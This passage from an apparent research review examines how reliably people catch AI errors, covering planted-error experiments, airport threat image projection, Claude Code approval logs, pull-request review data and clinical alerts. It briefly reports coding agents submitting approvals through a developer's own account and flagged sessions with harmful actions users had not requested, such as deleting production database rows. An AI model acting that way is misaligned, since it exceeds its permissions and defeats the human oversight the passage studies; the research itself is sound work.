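Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so every correct answer there was an override of the AI, and 58% is also the catch rate. That rate is weak, since guessing at random between "normal" and "abnormal" would average 50%.

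Answering before seeing the advice didn't help. In the last block, people who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away. A simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that gap, so I wouldn't conclude that answering first does harm, but the results show no sign of the benefit Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

One group answered before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly across the four blocks. The recordings therefore hadn't become harder, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Most troubling, these participants often had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. Only a minority reported noticing that the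 machine had got worse.

The experiment was artificial in that real systems seldom go from nine right out of ten to none within half an hour of work, and participants had no patient to examine or notes to consult. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched picture appeared together with the worst advice, so the study can't separate their effects. In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but people using it were right only 81% of the time, so some of their overrides replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

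Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Readers chose among several categories here, so these figures aren't comparable with the 58% for heart sounds.

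Changing what reviewers see has also had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display for people checking an agent's work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as Ortmann Lee recommends. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Unlike this display, the Duolingo change told reviewers what they had to find before they could agree with the AI. That may be why it worked better, though one uncontrolled comparison is weak evidence.

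### Defects that pass the tests

The studies so far asked for quick judgments on single items, but the work in a hybrid session is usually longer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the planted-error experiment closest to that work. In it, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which violated a less obvious requirement or mishandled an unusual case but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

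Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different choice of tasks would have changed the overall figure. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

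After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase, since everyone took the two halves in sequence. Still, the result is more encouraging for human review than most of those above, and it suggests that showing people their own mistakes helps them resolve more defects.

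A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the evidence that the difference isn't chance is modest (p = 0.046), so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, one correct task from the AI is enough to make a reviewer less alert within minutes of a visible failure.

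### Drafts that are not completely wrong

All these planted errors were clearly errors once someone looked. Much professional writing contains advice that a careful reviewer would have put differently, and it's harder to define what counts as catching an error in those cases.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change. Nobody planted the errors in these drafts or counted them all, so the study has no catch rate, but it does show what doctors do with ordinary faults.

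Doctors who could directly edit the drafts changed 34 of the 144 and passed the other 110 untouched. They corrected some clear mistakes. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and a doctor changed it to say that one does. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when surgery under local anaesthetic requires only two. But doctors said they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong". One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but passed a draft that said one week.

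Some of those 110 approvals may have been careful. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and less harmful than those doctors had written unaided. Direct editing took 28 seconds per answer on average and 50 seconds when the doctor made a change, which implies about 21 seconds for a draft left unchanged. The drafts were about 60 words long, so that was enough time to read one. The hair-washing case is harder to classify, because the doctor read the draft, noticed the disagreement and approved it anyway. In a log, that approval would look the same as one by someone who had read nothing.

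Reviewers may be more likely to correct an obvious fabrication. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result does show that busy professionals correct some errors.

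### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in routine work for years. Security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that threat image projection is used to give officers something to find, tell them at once how they did, and produce a hit rate, which is the catch rate for projected threats. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening. At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

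This is well above the overall catch rates in the AI studies above, the highest of which was 71% at Duolingo. The officers are trained and certified for this task, they know that fake threats are coming, and missing them has consequences. So the low rates elsewhere don't reflect a fixed limit on human attention. But the 88% may overstate how well the officers detect real threats, because they can learn to spot the fakes, and the hit rate then partly measures that skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the projected images and found, after correcting for how they had sampled them, that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

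Real threats may be much harder to find than planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% come from different tests in different places, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a catch rate on planted items may not hold for real ones. Likewise, if a benchmark plants a crude syntax error in code from a model whose real mistakes are subtle, reviewers will look better than they are.

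### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airports project fake threats partly because people become worse at finding things that seldom turn up. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of items that contain the target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established the effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same tendency in trained radiologists and American airport officers.

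Searchers miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they usually see. When targets are rare, they answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, which means they have become less willing to say "yes" at all, not simply worse at seeing. Duolingo's proctors shifted in the opposite direction when new guidelines made them readier to reject both fabricated and genuine alerts. A more recent account, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), attributes most misses to people's thoughts drifting from the task.

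The effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also produced more false alarms. Planting extra items isn't always the best use of effort, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having a second person look.

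Someone reviewing a very good AI is in a similar position to the officer at the X-ray machine. If the laboratory figures carried over, a reviewer facing 1,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, would catch 465 errors and miss 35. With a better AI that got only 10 wrong, the same reviewer would read 1,000 outputs to catch 7 errors and would miss 3. Improving the AI is still worthwhile because fewer errors get through, but each remaining error is about four times as likely to be missed.

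The figures may not apply to checking a contract or a program, which involves reading and reasoning, whereas finding a shape in a picture takes seconds. None of the AI studies above varied only the error rate. Anthropic's testers did worse after a long run of harmless requests, as expected from the effect, but boredom or a faster type of tester would produce the same pattern.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so experiments that plant many errors may overstate everyday performance. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a third of the programming tasks had a silent defect and another third failed openly. Schlicker and colleagues gave wrong advice on half of their recordings. If the AI in normal use errs once in a hundred outputs, people will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes than these experiments suggest. Planting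 errors at the natural rate avoids this problem, but measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors, and each reviewer would have to check many sound items for every planted one. Planting errors more often saves time, but it also changes the task, because reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking.

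## Logs from working systems

Companies, hospitals and public agencies record what people do with automated output in their ordinary work, and those records cover far more decisions than the experiments with planted errors. The logs include the reviewer's decision, but usually nobody has worked out which outputs were wrong.

### Permission requests and plans

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests comes from a log of this kind. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%, so the share that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Neither post gives the period or the group of users behind its figure. A better model, more habitual clicking or a different way of counting could each explain the drop.

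The later post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve before it starts work. They are 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a permission request, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people review some requests more carefully than others.

A user sees a plan before the work begins and already has a view on its subject. A permission request interrupts the work for approval of a single command, and may be one of many that day. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a classifier to list the decisions in each and attribute them to the user or the AI. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who leaves the "how" to the AI may have no opinion about a particular command.

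But the contrast could also arise without any difference in attention. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may press "reject" when they like most of a plan and want one thing changed. A plan also contains many choices. Suppose users object to 3% of individual choices in both plans and permission requests. A plan with 16 independent choices would then have a 39% chance of containing at least one they disliked (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Telling these explanations apart would require putting known errors into both plans and permission requests. The published figures cover only approvals and rejections, not decision times or which plans or commands were bad.

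According to the same post, 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that people still see. Users who approve routine commands without much scrutiny have often stopped Claude Code from asking about them. The remaining requests should be more doubtful and approved less often, which makes 97% look even higher.

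Anthropic also looked for harmful actions that got through. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from opted-in accounts, and had a model grade them for severity and whether the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions where the automated check made the decisions, 2.4% did. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary sessions, because all of these had been flagged, and users chose their own mode. The figures also don't show that someone clicked "approve" on each harmful command, since a standing rule could have allowed it.

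### Stepping in without being asked

A record of approvals also misses people who supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

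Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A log of approvals alone would make them seem to have given up on oversight. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder saw less of a change in the same data, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but the agent still ran uninterrupted in about 91% of turns.

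Part of the increase may come from how the product records disagreement. Users who approve each step can object by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption, but once they turn the requests off, they can object only by interrupting. Their interruptions could therefore rise even if they are no more vigilant. Users who reach hundreds of sessions may also have differed from the start, since many beginners never get that far.

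A user may interrupt an AI to add something they just thought of, even if the AI made no mistake. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent seems at least as likely an explanation for the drop as laxer supervision.

### Who reads AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which other people can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the main version. The hosting platform records each of these events and when it happened, which has made pull requests the largest source of data on how people review AI's work.

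*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record from inside a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

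| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more work. It would be odd for careful readers to find half as much to say about changes that were getting larger, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

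The company has seen no obvious damage so far from the loss of human review. Reverts, where someone undoes a merged change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many kinds of defect and don't capture how maintainable the code is. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of the problems that people would have caught. Still, much of the lost human review may have been finding very little.

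*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests in open-source projects that people wrote alone with those that a person submitted after working with an AI agent. Among merged pull requests, 79% of the AI-assisted ones had no comment or review from anyone other than the submitter and automated tools, compared with 20% of those written without AI.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of projects strongly affects whether maintainers seem to accept AI-assisted work with little review, as they do in those figures. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, the share without review was 29% for agents and 35% for people. Many of those reviews came from AI tools, though. In the paper's data, a person took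 part in reviewing 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones.

The reviews themselves did differ. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes in those projects were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of comments on human-written changes. A person who gives such an instruction has presumably noticed a problem, but Duma and colleagues classify these comments separately from review. Their "human review" category includes both a detailed criticism of the design and a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me).

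Both studies started from the same public dataset, but their figures differ widely even for human-written pull requests. Gao and colleagues found outside human feedback on 80% of merged human-written pull requests, whereas Duma and colleagues found human reviews on 31% of theirs. They sampled different pull requests and counted different kinds of activity as review. A benchmark that reports the share of work "reviewed by a human" without defining review could give a figure anywhere in that range.

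*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from over 50% early in its data to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human-written changes. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. If maintainers are deciding which changes are safe to merge without review, a missing review is sometimes the result of judgement.

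None of these logs records what the submitter did before opening the pull request, so someone who worked with an agent for an afternoon and read every line looks the same as someone who pasted in the result. Even the name on an approval can be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where coding agents submitted approvals through a developer's own account.

### Review time that isn't reading time

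The same platforms record when each event happened. Several studies have used these timestamps to test whether AI-written changes take longer to review, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | What the clock measures | Result for AI-written or AI-assisted changes |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | First human review to merging or closing, in one company | About 20% longer |
| Gao and colleagues | Time to close, for merged changes by newcomers to a project | 0.18 days on average, against 3.68 days without AI |
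| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Median time to merge | Shorter in every month |

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five received more comments.

The studies conflict partly because they held different things constant. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. The open-source averages mix easy and hard tasks, and Gao and colleagues suspect that people give AI agents the easy ones. An AI-assisted typo fix will merge sooner than a human redesign of the database, regardless of who reviews them or how well.

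More importantly, all of these measures track how long a pull request waited, including nights, weekends and time spent on other work. The company measure also starts at the first human review, so a reviewer who reads for an hour, approves and merges straight away adds almost nothing to it, while one who glances at the change on Friday, leaves a question and merges on Monday adds three days. The 20% is useful evidence that AI-written changes hold up the queue, but it can't show that anyone read them for 20% longer. To measure the time spent reviewing, the platform would have to record when the reviewer opened the change.

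### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

A figure from health insurance comes closer to measuring the review itself. In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal company documents, that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused payment on more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures Cigna would cover for it, and passed mismatches to a doctor to sign off.

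Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, which one doctor could do in two and a half working weeks. At one minute each, the same claims would have taken 5,000 hours, enough work to occupy about 15 doctors full time for the two months.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed claims in batches, 50 at a time in about ten seconds, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. The total time is still enough to tell, without an answer key, that doctors didn't read each patient file, because nobody can open and read 300,000 files in 100 hours. We can't tell from the time alone whether the refusals were wrong. If the software matched the codes correctly and the policy excluded the test, a doctor who read the file might have refused the claim too.

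Cigna disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them. It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to proceed.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

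The Cigna doctors and most Claude Code users went along with the software, but hospital prescribers usually override it. When a doctor orders a drug, the computer checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if they may interact badly. The doctor can override the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. Most of these systems use fixed lists rather than AI, but the doctor's position is similar to that of someone reviewing an AI's advice.

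*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Reviewers with the same override rate in an AI benchmark would seem extremely vigilant.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its in-house records system with a commercial one in 2015. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. An alert counted as accepted if the prescriber cancelled the new order or stopped the older drug.

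The 100% did not measure prescribers' judgement, because for the most severe interactions the old system would not let them continue without giving up one of the drugs. The new system allowed an override for every alert, so the drop is not by itself evidence that prescribers took less care. A fairer comparison follows the same pairs of drugs and uses moderately severe interactions, which prescribers could override in both systems.

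| Drug pair | Override possible in old system? | Accepted, old system | Accepted, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | No | 56 of 56 (100%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | No | 44 of 44 (100%) | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Yes | 212 of 716 (30%) | 158 of 1,773 (9%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Yes | 133 of 419 (32%) | 61 of 341 (18%) |

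Acceptance fell for these pairs as well, although the chemistry hadn't changed. One obvious possible cause is the rise in alerts that interrupted the prescriber, from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. The committee responsible for the alerts suspected this too, so it hid the least severe ones in March 2016. The number of interruptions halved, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

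Wright and colleagues think that the screen's design probably mattered more. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor picked the drug, and required a reason for any override it allowed. The new one held the alerts until the doctor was ready to sign the orders, showed them together, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click and no reason. This makes the alerts look more like Claude Code's permission requests. In both systems, most people do whatever lets them get on with the work most easily, which is clicking "approve" in Claude Code and "override" in the alert system. Under the old hard stop, everybody cancelled a drug because that was the easiest way forward.

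None of this shows that the overrides were mistakes. Wright and colleagues recorded what the prescriber did with the alert but didn't judge whether it was right for the patient. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and orders extra blood tests may be doing the right thing, but the log still counts that as an override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review, examined whether overrides were appropriate as well as how often they happened.

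*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* made that judgement case by case. It reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 primary-care providers with the highest override rates at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The alert system already screened out many unimportant warnings, so the proportion of appropriate overrides could be quite different elsewhere.

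At the teaching hospital with the 88.2% override rate, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted most of these recommendations. So few recommendations suggest that many of the alerts were rightly dismissed, and the study traced false alarms to faults such as a time window that was too wide. But a pharmacist's decision to recommend no change is also an approval, and the log can't show how careful the review was.

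### Risk scores that a fault had made wrong

In one working system, a software fault happened to provide the missing record of correct answers. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which calls to "screen in", or send to a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely the children are to come to the authorities' attention again or to be removed from home. The tool shows this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, it marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

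For some time, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly. Often a database query returned zero instead of the true value, so the screen showed a score that was too low, or sometimes too high. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores. They could then compare the score on the screen, the corrected score and the worker's decision for 11,802 reports, some of which predate the tool.

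The workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the scores they had seen. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Workers also screened in 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked mandatory by mistake, even though screening out a mandatory call required a supervisor's approval.

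A worker who ignored the tool could produce much the same pattern by listening to the caller and reading the file. But the tool did seem to change decisions. Before it arrived, workers screened in 58% of the calls that would have earned a mandatory mark, compared with 71% afterwards. The county also recorded what investigators did next. In the same band of displayed scores, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. By departing from the score, workers had found families who needed help, in the judgement of investigators who had visited the home. These outcomes are much better evidence of real checking than any override rate on its own.

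The corrected score is a statistical estimate, so a worker who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong. Workers followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory marks, and except among the highest scores, they showed little sign of correcting overestimates. Because nobody investigated the calls that workers screened out, the county has no comparable record of the children they missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to conditions that may have helped. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which often held the correct values that the tool had misread. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Nobody varied these conditions, so it's unclear which mattered. The researchers also ask whether staff who started after the tool arrived would do as well.

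## What reviewers say about their own checking

Logs leave out what the reviewer was thinking, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the person who clicked.

A reviewer who has just approved the surcharge repair might say "The repair works", "I'm sure it works" or "I spent ten minutes on it". The first statement is about the code, the second is about the reviewer's confidence, and the third is a memory of effort. Any of these can be true while the others are false: someone can spend ten minutes, feel sure and still miss the mistake at 20 kg. The first can be checked against a grader's result, the second against a record of how often the reviewer is right when equally sure, and the third against a clock. Several studies have collected both a statement and a measurement from the same people.

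### Feeling faster

The best-known gap between remembered and measured effort comes from a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, after forecasting how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

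Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The trial was small and the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

The measured times were also self-reports. Developers wrote down how long each task had taken when they finished it, and screen recordings provided a check on many of these times. Their task-by-task reports conflicted with their retrospective estimates for the whole study on whether AI had helped.

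The overall estimate is harder to get right because it requires a developer to judge how long the same task would have taken without AI. Noting the time spent on a finished task doesn't require that comparison. The developers were also reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't (1 would be a perfect correlation). So "I spent ten minutes on this repair" probably deserves more trust than "checking the AI's work is quicker than doing it myself". The trial can't confirm this for review, since developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output.

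The tools have improved a great deal since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. A reviewer who supervises several agents would have the same trouble reporting a review time.

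METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so a developer who says today that it speeds them up may well be right. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated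 their gains.

Most respondents answered fairly consistently, but people can also be consistent about a mistaken belief. A developer may also be right about their own speed and unaware of the problems it causes other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from the development tools of 22,000 developers. In those records, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains.

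### More confident, but not more accurate

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied confidence among 410 paid annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York. Annotators decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by an AI. The researchers preregistered their predictions before collecting the data, including that the suggestions would save time.

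Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked those who saw suggestions to rate them. Annotators with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the test questions the researchers mixed in to check basic understanding. Each person saw only two of these questions, and they were easy, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

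When five people labelled an excerpt unaided, a majority chose about 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. In groups that saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

This would distort any benchmark that used the reviewed labels as its answer key. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when an AI finds more of the right labels and falls when it adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of Llama, another AI model whose suggestions went to a different group, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

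These themes are open to interpretation, so the unaided labels aren't necessarily correct, and some suggestions may have pointed annotators to a theme they had missed. But the annotators' answers to the test questions showed no sign that their confidence came from a better grasp of the material.

Puzzles with a single right answer allow a more direct comparison. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

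In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

| | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
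| Participants opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Participants followed the AI, if they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure leaves out everyone who never opened the chat. Across all puzzles where the AI had a wrong answer, participants consulted it and followed it about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

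Even the 42% overstates the harm done by the AI, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better estimate. The 80% is narrower but still matters for review, because it measures how often people who have looked at a wrong AI answer let it stand.

After the puzzles, participants rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. Those with access to the chatbot averaged 77.0 and those without it 65.3. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because the group with access got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for the others. But the AI was wrong about half the time, so accuracy was only about 5 points higher, while confidence was about 12 points higher. If the ratings are read as guesses at the percentage correct, which is not quite what participants were asked for, people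 without AI overestimated themselves by about 20 points and people with it by about 26. People who had received more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. They got 74% of the puzzles right when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong, but on average they were about equally confident in both cases. Each extra 10 points of confidence did go with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, which would turn a 50% chance of being right into about 55%. That is too weak to show that a particular answer is right, but it could help decide which answers to check again.

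About half of these participants also earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether it was right. Among participants who opened the chat, those given the bonus and feedback rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the rest. Their confidence did not reliably change, so an evaluation that measured only confidence would have missed the improvement.

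The participants solved short puzzles, and nobody had asked them to review anything. Shaw told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't map how people use AI in everyday life. A professional who knows the subject may judge their own answers better.

### Failing to notice a failing system

Professional training didn't reliably help in the heart-sound experiment, in which the AI's advice went from nearly always right to always wrong over 40 recordings. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) told Schlicker and colleagues without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had got worse.

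Whether people say they noticed a problem depends heavily on how the question is worded. An open question misses people who had a vague suspicion or didn't think it worth mentioning. A direct question may lead some people to say yes because it implies there was something to notice. No group in the experiment used an AI that stayed reliable, so the results can't show how many people would have reported a decline that never happened.

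Participants also rated their trust in the AI after every fifth recording, and those ratings fell over the session. The minority who noticed the decline could account for the entire drop. Others may also have begun to doubt the system without being able to say why, in which case the repeated short questions detected doubts that the question at the end missed.

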